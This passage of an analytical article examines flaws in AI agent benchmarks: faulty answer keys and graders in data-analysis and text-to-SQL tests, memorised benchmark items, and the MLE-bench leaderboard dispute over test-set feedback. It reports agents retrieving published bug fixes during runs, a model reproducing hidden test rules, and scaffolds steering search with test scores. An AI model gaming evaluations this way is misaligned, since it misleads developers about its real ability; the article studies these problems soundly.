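where p is the share of sound questions that the agent gets right, and m is the share of faulty questions on which it repeats the mistake. With f at 20%, an agent that never repeats a mistake can't score above 80. If its p rises from 50% to 80%, its score rises by only 24 points, from 40 to 64. But an agent whose p stays at 50% can gain 12 points by raising m from zero to 60%. Wrong keys therefore shrink real gains and also make room for false ones.

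### Faults in data-analysis benchmarks

Nie and colleagues removed questions they judged impossible to score fairly. One DAEval question asks whether vaccination rates differ between vaccines and requires a p-value to four decimal places, but the key contains only the word "no". A QRData question has three options, and both A and B are "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". Others had a key that didn't fit the question. Nie and colleagues repaired questions whose only problem was a typo or an unclear rule about rounding or punctuation.

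Faults like these account for at least 19 of the questions removed from DAEval, or 7% of its original questions. There is no similar minimum for QRData, because the shortcut filter could account for most or all of the questions removed from it.

DAEval's answer key consists of answers on which three attempts by an AI agent agreed, which makes its faults less surprising. Requiring agreement filters out random errors, but not those that occur when the agent misreads a question the same way every time.

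Egg and colleagues restricted DABstep to short factual answers so that a program could mark them without a language model, though the program still has to accept equivalent answers, such as "forty-two" for "42". They keep most of the answer key secret, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the key but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

### Half the questions in a popular benchmark

The most thorough audits come from a neighbouring task called text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two of its best-known benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0. They had an AI agent test each reference query against the database and write a report on any problem. It flagged 274 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset,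 and human experts confirmed 228 of these. The experts then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere and added the results of an earlier audit. They ended up with 263 faulty questions, or 52.8%. In the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, they found faults in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries, or 62.8%. (Spider's makers updated those queries shortly after the audit.)

More than half of the faulty questions in each benchmark involve a misunderstanding of the database. Others involve ignorance of the subject or simple slips:

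- A BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten.
- Some reference queries on Formula 1 treat drivers who finished a lap behind the leader as if they hadn't finished.
- A query for the slowest lap sorts times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes.
- A Spider query swaps latitude and longitude.

An error rate of 52.8% doesn't mean that 52.8% of marks are wrong. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as faulty, and a flawed query sometimes returns the right answer anyway. To find out how much the errors matter, they took a random 100 questions from BIRD's full development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 agents on both versions. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. The order changed a lot:

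| Agent | Rank before correction | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. The small sample of 100 questions doesn't seem to be the main reason the ranking changed. Before correction, the ranking on the sample closely matched the ranking on all 1,534 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32.

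It is less clear whether the new ranking is the correct one. Jin and Zhu rewrote 41 queries, but they also rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the accompanying hints, which gave the agents clearer instructions. When human experts corrected only the queries, the resulting ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking after all the corrections. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether agents should be expected to handle vague questions.

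A corrected benchmark may still contain errors. The earlier audit, by a team at Arcwise, found errors in 161 of the same 498 Mini-Dev questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used Arcwise's corrected version as its test set after two of its authors checked the corrections. Those corrections may well be sound, but Jin and Zhu found another 102 faulty questions.

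### When the grader is too strict

A wrong key isn't always the costliest fault. ELT-Bench asks agents to collect data from several sources, load them into a warehouse and transform them into 203 specified tables. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, an agent had produced only 2 correct tables. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, ran the same scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 46. They then looked into all 660 columns in which the new agent's output didn't match the key:

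| Cause of the mismatch | Columns |
|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 |
| The grader rejected an equivalent answer | 156 |
| The description of the column was ambiguous | 32 |
| The key was wrong | 30 |

In one of the rejected columns, the agent wrote a growth rate as 0.0441, while the answer key had 4.41, in per cent. Fixing the grader alone raised the count from 46 tables to 61. Removing the 30 wrong columns alone raised it to 50, and doing both raised it to 66, or 32.5%. Zanoli and colleagues left the ambiguous descriptions in place because they think agents should be able to handle them.

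They removed the wrong columns because they couldn't establish the right values. One column is supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the answer key marks users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who rank 306th, and omits users with more than 87,000. Three engineers independently wrote queries for all 30 columns, and pairs of them agreed on only 58% on average.

Graders of scientific analyses have similar trouble with numbers that depend on the method. SpatialBench tests agents on data about where genes are active in tissue. One task expects a correlation of 0.62 between two genes, and the grader failed a human expert who reached the intended biological conclusion but got 0.85. For *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, LatchBio gave all 159 tasks to experts who saw only what an agent would see, and kept the 115 that at least one expert passed. The models' scores rose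 by 11.6 points on average, and their ranking stayed the same. But part of that rise may come from dropping hard tasks along with faulty ones, since experts failed two of ten tasks that other experts had already passed.

### BixBench and its corrected version

Among data-analysis benchmarks, BixBench comes closest to having a widely used corrected release. Its creator, FutureHouse, had a language model draft questions about real biological datasets from records of finished analyses, then asked analysts to approve, edit or reject each one. This method tends to produce questions that make sense only to someone who has seen the original analysis. For instance, *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which reviews all 205 tasks in the current version, found questions about genes that change "across all comparisons" where it's unclear whether a gene must change in every comparison or at least one.

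Phylo, a company that makes a biology agent called Biomni Lab, sampled questions from BixBench, dropped some faulty ones, revised others and released 50 as BixBench-Verified-50. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) gives the scores of four agents on both versions:

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified-50 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
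| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

The two highest-scoring agents gained the most, and Biomni Lab's lead over the last agent grew from 14 points to 27. Phylo chose the questions, and it had an interest in the result because it makes Biomni Lab, the winner. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phylo's experts revised only 17 of the 50 questions. If Biomni Lab had failed all 17 before the revision and passed them all afterwards, its score would have risen by 34 points. It rose by more than that, so some of the rise must come from which questions Phylo kept or from chance.

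Agents in the original BixBench study scored at most about 21%. Biomni Lab's 52.2% is about 31 points higher on roughly the same benchmark, which has since shrunk from 296 questions to 205, and its score on the cleaned-up selection of 50 questions is nearly 37 points higher still. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports even higher scores on those 50 questions. The gap between these scores and the original 21% reflects both better agents and easier marking.

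Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at Phylo, also had five language models check the 50 questions for inconsistencies. For under $15, the models together found 20 of the 24 separate problems that the experts had fixed. All five also found a problem that the experts had missed, a reference analysis that leaves out two samples although the agent isn't told to exclude them. The same method found 12 faults in another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, that the benchmark's developers confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped to review the tasks. One task requires drugs to be given in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grader checks for the name "Foscarnet".

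### Who gains from the errors?

Most of these corrections raised scores, which suggests that the errors understate agents' skill more than they overstate it. This is likely because a question usually has many possible wrong answers, so an agent rarely matches a wrong key by accident. An agent that answers correctly, however, loses the point whenever the key is wrong. Better agents should therefore lose more points to wrong keys, which is consistent with the BixBench results.

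But the way people look for errors exaggerates the pattern. Zanoli and colleagues examined only the columns that the agent had failed, so they could not have found any that it had wrongly passed. Jin and Zhu's sample is more informative because they drew it at random. On average, correction changed 16.4 of an agent's 100 marks from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so about a third of the changes took credit away. ScienceAgentBench's corrected scores also moved in both directions, depending on the model.

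Loose graders are harder to notice because developers rarely complain when a wrong answer passes. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader accepts any response that contains the right answer, even alongside wrong ones. On a question like the one about card schemes, an agent could pass by naming them all. The benchmark's makers accept this because catching the extra errors would require a human or a language model. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring a complete table as the answer. Its grader ignores column names and harmless differences in format, but it fails a table with a missing or extra row.

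### Can an agent learn the annotators' mistakes?

Developers who tune a system on one benchmark for long enough will tend to keep whatever raises the score, including habits that match mistakes in the answer key. For example, on seven of the Spider questions, the grader fails every answer unless the query deletes quotation marks from the results. The questions don't mention this, so a careful analyst would fail all seven, but a system tuned on Spider could learn to do it.

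DABstep gives developers plenty of opportunity for this kind of learning. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) stripped out the names, months and thresholds that vary between DABstep's questions and found 113 distinct forms, 12 of which cover half the benchmark. A developer who worked out how the key handles those 12 would affect half the score. Some of that knowledge would be legitimate, since every company has its own definitions that a new analyst has to learn, but learning to reproduce the key's mistakes would be of no use outside the benchmark.

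The most direct evidence that a system has learned such mistakes comes from two questions in Jin and Zhu's audit where the annotators forgot to remove duplicates before counting. CHESS removed them and was marked wrong, while SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, left them in and was marked right. SFT CodeS-15B's overall score fell from 56% to 52% after correction. These results are consistent with it having learned the mistake from annotators, but a model could also make this mistake without learning it from them.

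Experiments on training data suggest the same thing. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) trained models on a corrected part of BIRD's training set. They scored 8.2 to 13.9 points higher than models trained with the same method on the original questions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that reviewers had found errors in 61.1% of the training questions they checked. Faulty examples therefore lower scores, but they may do so only by confusing the model, not by teaching it the annotators' habits. A better test would score both models against the original and corrected answer keys for the same test questions. If the model trained on faulty examples has learned the annotators' habits, it should trail the other model by much less on the original keys than on the corrected ones, or even outscore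 it on the original keys.

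## How much do agents gain from solutions that already exist?

Kaggle winners often publish their methods and code when a contest ends, and MLE-bench uses only finished contests. An agent can get hold of these solutions in three ways:

- The language model may have read them in training.
- The agent may find them on the web during the run.
- The scaffold may come with a knowledge base that its developers compiled from past contests.

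Researchers can measure how much agents gain from web search or a knowledge base by switching off the search or emptying the knowledge base, but they have to estimate the effect of training indirectly.

### What the model read in training

Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 by measuring how familiar each contest was to the base model of GPT-4o, the version not yet trained to follow instructions. A language model gives a probability to each successive word or word fragment of a text, and the probabilities tend to be higher for text it was trained on. They measured familiarity as the average of these probabilities over a contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, most of them by winners explaining their approach. They found no correlation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a contest and the model's score in it.

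They then rewrote all 75 contest descriptions, removing each contest's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. A program that compares code also found no plagiarism in the medal-winning submissions.

These checks could easily have missed a moderate effect. Given the standard errors (1.0 and 0.6 points), rewriting the descriptions could have lowered GPT-4o's score by up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of its total. Rewriting also doesn't disguise the data files, and a model might recognise a contest from its column names. Famous contests attract more teams, which probably raises the score needed for gold. Chan and colleagues measured GPT-4o against that score, so the higher threshold could have cancelled out any benefit from familiarity in the correlation.

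GPT-4o may also have been too weak to use what it remembered, since only 55% of its attempts produced a valid submission. A better agent can do more with the same partly remembered solution. Chan and colleagues gave "no guarantees about future models" and acknowledged that reused strategies are hard to detect. There were already signs of memorisation. GPT-4's base model could recite rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic contest, and Chan and colleagues had to stop testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google's filter kept blocking its output as recitation.

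Some newer models have memorised whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four recent base models on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and science. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which was in the prompt. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the reference answer word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaked 9%.

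The study then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its 16.6-point drop may overstate how much the leaked questions inflated its score, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. The adjusted scores can also be too high, since exact matching misses reworded questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, describes finding Chinese translations of a benchmark's mathematics problems in training data. Some had a slightly different final question, such as one asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

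None of the 20 benchmarks tests data-science agents. The closest evidence is from Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Nvidia's team found some of the benchmark's task descriptions nearly word for word in agent training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro produced rules found only in the benchmark's hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, by an AI judge's count, compared with one task for its predecessor. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbook ranges are fairly standard, so a good guess could explain that case, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the rise from one task to nine.

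Developers now also train agents on Kaggle contests. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent trained on tasks from finished contests. This is a sensible way to teach machine learning, but a high score on a contest the agent practised on is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

No one knows how much training exposure adds to recent medal rates. Chan and colleagues ran their checks on a model that won medals in under 9% of attempts. The systems that now win medals in more than 60% could have gained much more from exposure, or almost nothing.

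### What the agent finds during the run

MLE-bench forbids agents from looking up solutions to its contests, but some scaffolds search the web for methods. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes one that starts by searching for suitable models and example code, then improves its solution one part at a time. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won medals in 43.9% of attempts on the 22 low-complexity contests, while AIDE did so in 25.8% with the same model. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, so search may account for only part of the 18-point difference.

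Some of that gain would probably carry over to new tasks. In image contests, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a design from 2015, while MLE-STAR tended to use newer, better ones. Anyone with a new set of images could look up the same designs. But a web search can also return a write-up of the contest's winning solution. Jin and colleagues point out that there is no report of MLE-STAR limiting its search to material on other tasks.

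*MLE-STAR* checks for copying by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the agent's solutions with 25 top discussion posts from seven contests (75 pairs). Gemini judged every solution novel. But it only had to decide whether the solution "just copy and pastes" the post, so an agent that took the winner's idea and wrote its own code would pass.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, came closer to measuring the value of material about the same contest. They collected discussions and notebooks that people had posted before each contest's deadline, so agents could read what human competitors could have read but not the winners' later write-ups. They then compared scaffolds on 20 of the easier MLE-bench contests, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the language model and five hours per contest:

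| Scaffold | Human competitors beaten, on average |
|---|---|
| AIDE | 51.2% |
| AIDE with a popular notebook | 46.9% |
| AIDE with search over popular posts and notebooks | 51.0% |
| CoMind, built to use such material | 66.8% |

Letting AIDE search other people's work didn't raise its average, though it improved AIDE's results on most of the paper's other measures. Search helped on the four tabular contests and hurt on the three text-classification ones, perhaps because popular notebooks can need more time or data than the agent had. CoMind's results fell significantly without access to others' work, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the scaffold uses it.

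Li, Sun and colleagues also entered CoMind in eight contests that were still open, so there was no winning write-up for it to find or have memorized. It beat 92.6% of the human competitors on average. But it could still read public notebooks, and it improved on the best public notebook in only five of the eight contests.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) measures this more directly for software engineering. It compares agents' scores on SWE-bench Pro, which asks them to fix real bugs whose fixes are already public, with and without access to the web and the project's later history. The study comes from Cursor, which sells one of the tested models, Composer 2.5. Blocking access lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, but lowered the older Opus 4.6's by less than one point. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual,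 Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with access and 6.0 without. If the block only stopped agents from looking up existing fixes, about 60% of the 14.8-point lead came from Opus 4.8 gaining more from those fixes than Opus 4.6 did.

Even so, an agent that looks up an answer may not have needed it. Jain found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55 of its 87 points. Its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve fixes, so it could apparently have fixed most of those bugs itself. These results may not apply to Kaggle, because a winning Kaggle solution, unlike a bug fix that an agent can paste in, still has to run on the agent's hardware within the time limit.

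### Lessons from other contests

A knowledge base can help an agent without containing the answer to its task. Jin and colleagues built a benchmark, MLE-InsightBench, to measure how much it helps. They collected 160 Kaggle contests launched since 2020, all with public write-ups from top teams, and sorted them into 12 domains such as medical images and time series. The agent had to solve one contest from each domain. The other 148 served as sources of advice, after a check that none of the 12 target contests could have influenced them.

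An AI agent read the winners' write-ups and code from the source contests and wrote three types of insight:

- 148 competition insights explain the decisions behind the winning solutions to one contest.
- 12 domain insights combine these into general advice for a domain.
- 16 improvement insights describe common problems in development and how competitors fixed them.

Most insights pair a condition with an action, so that the solving agent can skip advice that doesn't apply. The agent that wrote them had to link each one to passages in its sources, and a blocklist of 1,985 web address patterns kept it away from pages about the targets. The solving agent had no web search at all. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 12 hours and one graphics card per run, and attempted each target six times under each condition:

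| Insights available | Normalised hidden score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | |
| Domain only | 0.595 | +96.9% |
| Competition only | 0.608 | +101.4% |
| Improvement only | 0.611 | +102.1% |
| All three, all in the prompt | 0.673 | +122.8% |
| All three, most loaded on request | 0.676 | +123.9% |

The 123.9% refers to a normalised score, on which 0 is the worst run on each target and 1 is the best, among the runs with no insights and those with all three types. A moderate improvement can look huge on this scale, so the figure doesn't mean that predictions became more than twice as accurate. In a contest on matching photographs of the same scene, the normalised score rose by 681%, while accuracy rose from 21.1 to 35.2. Still, with insights on request, the average improved on all 12 targets, and on 11 of them by more than chance would explain.

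Advice can improve the analysis itself, as in a contest to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will produce and use. During the real forecast, data on recent production and consumption arrive two days late. In one run without insights, the agent built a model that relied on averages ending two hours before each forecast. Its error was 29 in validation but 234 on the hidden test, where the recent values it needed were missing.

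The insights came from contests on COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales. They included advice to use only information that would be available at the time of the forecast. An agent that followed this advice had a slightly worse validation error of 32, but its hidden error was only 57. Over six runs each, the average hidden error was 228 without insights and 65 with them. None of the source contests in this domain involved energy, so the agent can't have copied a solution from them. It avoided a form of data leakage that a careful analyst would also look for.

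Most of the benefit seems to come from general advice like this. When the agent could load insights on request, it opened the full text of an insight in only 19 of 72 runs. In the others, it had only the domain insight and one-line descriptions of the rest. Some lessons were more specific, though. For the photograph contest, Image Matching 2025, one source was the 2024 edition of the same contest. Using it is fair, but a company with an unusual problem may have no earlier version of that problem to learn from.

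Stronger models also benefit from insights. In the photograph contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 42.8 without insights, just under the gold-medal threshold of 43.3, and 52.0 with them. On a second target, the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and neither model reached the human median with or without insights.

Jin and colleagues couldn't control what the models had read in training. They argue that this affects runs with and without insights equally, so it may inflate the scores but shouldn't explain the difference between them. Their argument is probably mostly right, but an insight could also help a model recall a winning solution it would otherwise have missed. The model that wrote the insights may also have seen solutions to the target contests in training, although it had to support its advice with passages from other contests.

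### When does a knowledge base leak?

Lessons from other contests can help an agent a lot, so a scaffold's knowledge base is not by itself a reason to dismiss its medal rate. The developer still has to show that the knowledge base contains only lessons from other contests.

Some developers exclude only the target contest by name, but code from its solutions can still reach the agent through other contests. Jin and colleagues give the example of the AI Mathematical Olympiad series, in which Progress Prize 2 builds on Progress Prize 1. One gold-medal notebook from the second contest reuses code from the first contest's winning solution. An agent working on Progress Prize 1 could therefore get that code from the notebook, even with the first contest filtered out by name.

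Several entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard used outside knowledge bases, and developers of such knowledge bases typically don't report whether they excluded the test contests. The leaderboard, which Chan and colleagues set up, has a column for known leaks of test labels but none for outside knowledge, so readers can't tell from it whether a system learned from similar contests or from the one it was solving.

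There is also no good estimate of how many more medals a data-science agent would win if it could read the winner's write-up. Jin and colleagues kept the targets' own solutions out of every condition, so they measured the value of legitimate lessons and not the extra gain from a leak. Li, Sun and colleagues gave agents material about the same contest, but only from before the deadline.

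## Do test scores and answers leak into the agents' runs?

An agent with no access to published solutions can still benefit from test-set feedback, which means using test scores to steer or stop its search. For example, if its scaffold grades every candidate solution against the test answers, the agent can keep the one that scores best. MLE-bench's format checker gives the agent no score, but developers have the answers and the grading program on their computers, so they can build a scaffold that calls the program during a run. Readers cannot detect this from the final medal rate.

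### Picking the best of many scores

Take an agent that writes 100 candidate solutions, each of which would be right about 80% of cases in the long run. On a test set of 1,000 rows, each candidate's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the candidates make their mistakes independently, the best of the 100 will show an accuracy about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, on average:

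80% + 2.5 × 1.26 ≈ 83.2%

The agent submits that candidate and gets credit for 83.2%, but the candidate will be right only 80% of the time on new data. The analyst who chose between twenty loan models also got a validation score that was too high by luck, and the test set then showed this. An agent that chooses on the test set has no unused data left for that check.

The size of the test set affects the best observed score more than the number of candidates does. With 500 candidates instead of 100, the best observed score would be about 83.8%. With 100 candidates but only 100 test rows, it would be about 90%.

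A scaffold can inflate the result even if it tells the agent only whether it has won a medal. Suppose bronze requires 82% in the example with 1,000 rows. A single candidate has a 6% chance of reaching that by luck. An agent that can try 20 independent candidates and stop when one wins a medal has a 71% chance.

Real candidates aren't independent, because an agent usually changes one part of a solution that already works. Most of its candidates get the same rows wrong. These shared mistakes move all the scores together, so they don't give any candidate an advantage. If the correlation between candidates' scores is ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the gain of 3.2 points falls to 1.0.

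This is probably one reason human competitors on Kaggle overfit so little. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores from more than 100 Kaggle contests. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though many competitors had repeatedly adjusted their models to the public score. Large test sets and Kaggle's limits on daily submissions probably helped too.

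Their result suggests that reusing a test set often inflates scores only slightly through luck. But agents can try far more candidates, and some of MLE-bench's test sets are tiny. Human competitors were also scored on private rows that they hadn't used to choose a model. An agent with test-set feedback chooses its model using the same rows that decide its medal, so the full boost from a lucky choice counts toward the medal.

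### Why agents gain more than luck

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much agents could gain by choosing their final solution on the test set. They ran their AIRA-dojo agents on MLE-bench's 22 low-complexity contests and let them choose by validation score, as the rules require. If each agent had instead chosen the candidate with the best test score from the same search, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. That is a large difference, given that their best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts, and it comes from using the test scores only once, at the end. An agent that sees them throughout its run can also use them to decide which solutions to develop further.

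*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that much of this gap came from unreliable validation. In the usual setup, the agent makes its own validation split, writes its own evaluation code and reports its own score. A lucky split can make a mediocre solution look good. The study also found bugs that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, after which the search kept building on a worthless solution.

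They took evaluation out of the agents' hands. Before the search began, they split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. The splits stayed the same for every candidate. Agents saw their scores on the first 10% but never the labels, and neither the agents nor the search used the second 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared this protocol with the usual one on 30 MLE-bench contests:

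| Validation | Human competitors beaten after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent itself | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The gains are slightly lower in the paper's text, at 13.0 and 18.4 points. The agents did not improve with two more days of work when they used their own validation, but they kept improving with the fixed and hidden splits, although they had less training data.

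Under the new protocol, choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points. That figure can't be compared directly with the 9 to 13 points in the earlier study, which measured medals on other contests. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that choosing the final solution on the rows that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched rows, which they take as further evidence that agents weren't overfitting much. They conclude that noise in the evaluation caused the decline that earlier studies had attributed to overfitting, though they warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more compute.

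Test-set feedback rewards models that happen to do well on the particular test rows, but it also gives the agent a reliable check that can steer it towards better models. Developers can provide much of that check without using the test set, by hiding part of the training data from the agent and scoring its models on that part. This is an incomplete substitute when the test set differs from the training data, for example because it comes from a later period. Test scores then contain information about the future that no analyst would have. A medal rate achieved with test-set feedback may therefore reflect better models, but it isn't comparable with one achieved without it.

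### The leaderboard dispute

This problem became a public dispute in February 2026. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026), a developer of the LoongFlow agent, submitted a medal rate of 62.7% to the official MLE-bench leaderboard. Another user read the agent's public code and objected that the agent scored every candidate on the test answers and used the result to guide its search. The user called this "fundamentally equivalent to training on the test set" and asked for such entries to have their own leaderboard. A second user pointed out that nobody could check closed-source entries for the same practice. A maintainer replied that developers don't have to publish their code, and accepted the entry on 20 February.

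By 13 March, the leaderboard had a disclaimer about leakage. OpenAI ticks an entry in the "Known Leakage" column when the agent's own developers say it uses leaked test labels. It ticked two entries, LoongFlow and Disarray, the latter of whose reported result was 77.8%.

Test labels can also leak without any feedback from the grader. OpenAI lists four contests, on gestures, smartphone positions, kidney images and requests for free pizza, in which files given to the agent reveal test answers. It has postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark so that existing results stay comparable. These four contests out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate, and they add that much only if the agent would otherwise have won no medal in any of them.

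The maintainers then moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article that promotes a rival agent from Baidu, dates the move to 23 March. Within days, an outside user posted a review of the code and technical reports behind every entry. According to the review, two more systems still on the main board had used test-set feedback.

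The first was Baidu's Famou-Agent, which had three entries, including the highest on the main board at 64.4%. The user found only one program for evaluating MLE-bench candidates in its public code, and that program used the test score to steer the search. The Famou-Agent team had said that all feedback came from a separate validation set, and Machine Heart also reports that the 64.4% involved no private feedback. According to the user, the team emptied the code repository on 15 March and had published no code supporting its account. However, BenMyoung, a developer of another competing agent, says in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the public code belonged to version 1 of Famou-Agent. The 64.4% came from version 2, so the code is weak evidence about how the team got that score.

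The second system was Leeroo's KAPSO, at 50.7%. It graded every valid candidate on the test set and stopped once one had won a medal. Its developers describe this stopping rule in their own paper. KAPSO got less information from the test set than an agent that receives a score for every candidate, but as the example with 20 candidates shows, a stopping rule can still raise the medal rate considerably.

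The user also found that only 15 of the 28 entries on the main board had published complete code. Another eight had published some of their code, and five had published neither code nor a technical report. The maintainers had moved two teams that disclosed what they did, but assumed that teams that disclosed less had followed the rules. The user argued that this discourages openness, and proposed a single leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

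The user who had objected to LoongFlow took the opposite view, arguing that disclosing test-set feedback doesn't make the score valid, so such an entry shouldn't compete with the others. That is right about known cases, but separate tables make the main leaderboard trustworthy only if someone checks every entry, and nobody outside the teams can check the 13 that haven't published complete code. Columns would at least let readers see which claims nobody has checked.

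### How hard it is to check from outside

Outsiders could only partly check BenMyoung's own entry, Cobra Agent, which BenMyoung works on and the company Dalpha makes. BenMyoung said the agent had chosen its submissions using only internal validation. After other users asked questions, Dalpha published some of the code the agent had written. On 12 April, one user noticed that Cobra Agent's tool for checking the format of a submission ran the full grading program, which returns a score, instead of the official checker, which doesn't. The agent had called this tool five times or fewer in some runs and more than 20 times in others. BenMyoung answered that the tool discarded the score and told the agent only whether the file was valid. Dalpha didn't share the logs or the rest of the software, so outsiders could neither confirm nor refute this answer.

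Another user looked into AI4Code, a contest to put a programming notebook's cells in order. Cobra Agent had scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the 0.853 needed for bronze, while no other agent had scored above 0.836. The user found six design choices in its code that also appear in the winning solution, which had been public since 2022. The user didn't accuse Dalpha of anything and noted that a language model could have learned the approach from public Kaggle pages. BenMyoung credited the way the agent changes direction when it stops making progress. Outsiders can't tell without the full trajectory whether the agent found the design through its own experiments or the design came from the language model's training data.

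The maintainers paused new submissions in a note dated 24 April. On 14 May, warlockee (2026), a developer of the Orze agent, mentioned the pause but submitted *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* to put the result on record. At the start of the entry, the developer declared that the scaffold gives the agent no signals from the test set.

Such a declaration covers only one kind of problem. Orze's 90.9% is 20 medals in 22 low-complexity contests, from a single run. One of the 22, about passengers on a spaceship, isn't on OpenAI's list of low-complexity contests, and Orze leaves out one that is, about New York taxi fares. The agent won gold in the spaceship contest. It won no medal in the taxi contest, and warlockee blames that on a fault in the grader. On OpenAI's list, the result would be 19 medals out of 22, or 86.4%.

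### How much of the rise survives?

The outside user's review includes a table that gives the hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback of each entry, as far as the user could establish them. By this count, 15 of the 28 main-board entries drew on outside knowledge and four used test-set feedback. For another three, the user couldn't verify either. The table makes it possible to apply stricter and stricter rules and see what the highest remaining score is:

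| Entries that count | Highest medal rate | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| All, including the two that the maintainers moved | 77.8% | Disarray |
| Main board only | 64.4% | Famou-Agent 2.0 |
| No test-set feedback, according to the agent's code | 61.3% | MLEvolve |
| No test-set feedback or outside knowledge, according to the developers' paper | 61.3% | PiEvolve |
| Neither, according to the paper and published code | 39.6% | Operand |
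| Neither, with the agent's complete code published | 31.6% | AIRA-dojo |

AIDE's 17.1% from October 2024 meets even the strictest rule, so it can serve as the starting point for every row.

Test-set feedback doesn't explain the rise from 17% to over 60%. MLEvolve reached 61.3% in half the standard time and, by the user's reading of its code, without that feedback. But it had outside knowledge, which can greatly improve an agent's results even when it contains only lessons from other contests. The large drop in the table appears when agents must have neither test-set feedback nor outside knowledge, and it must be possible to check this in their code.

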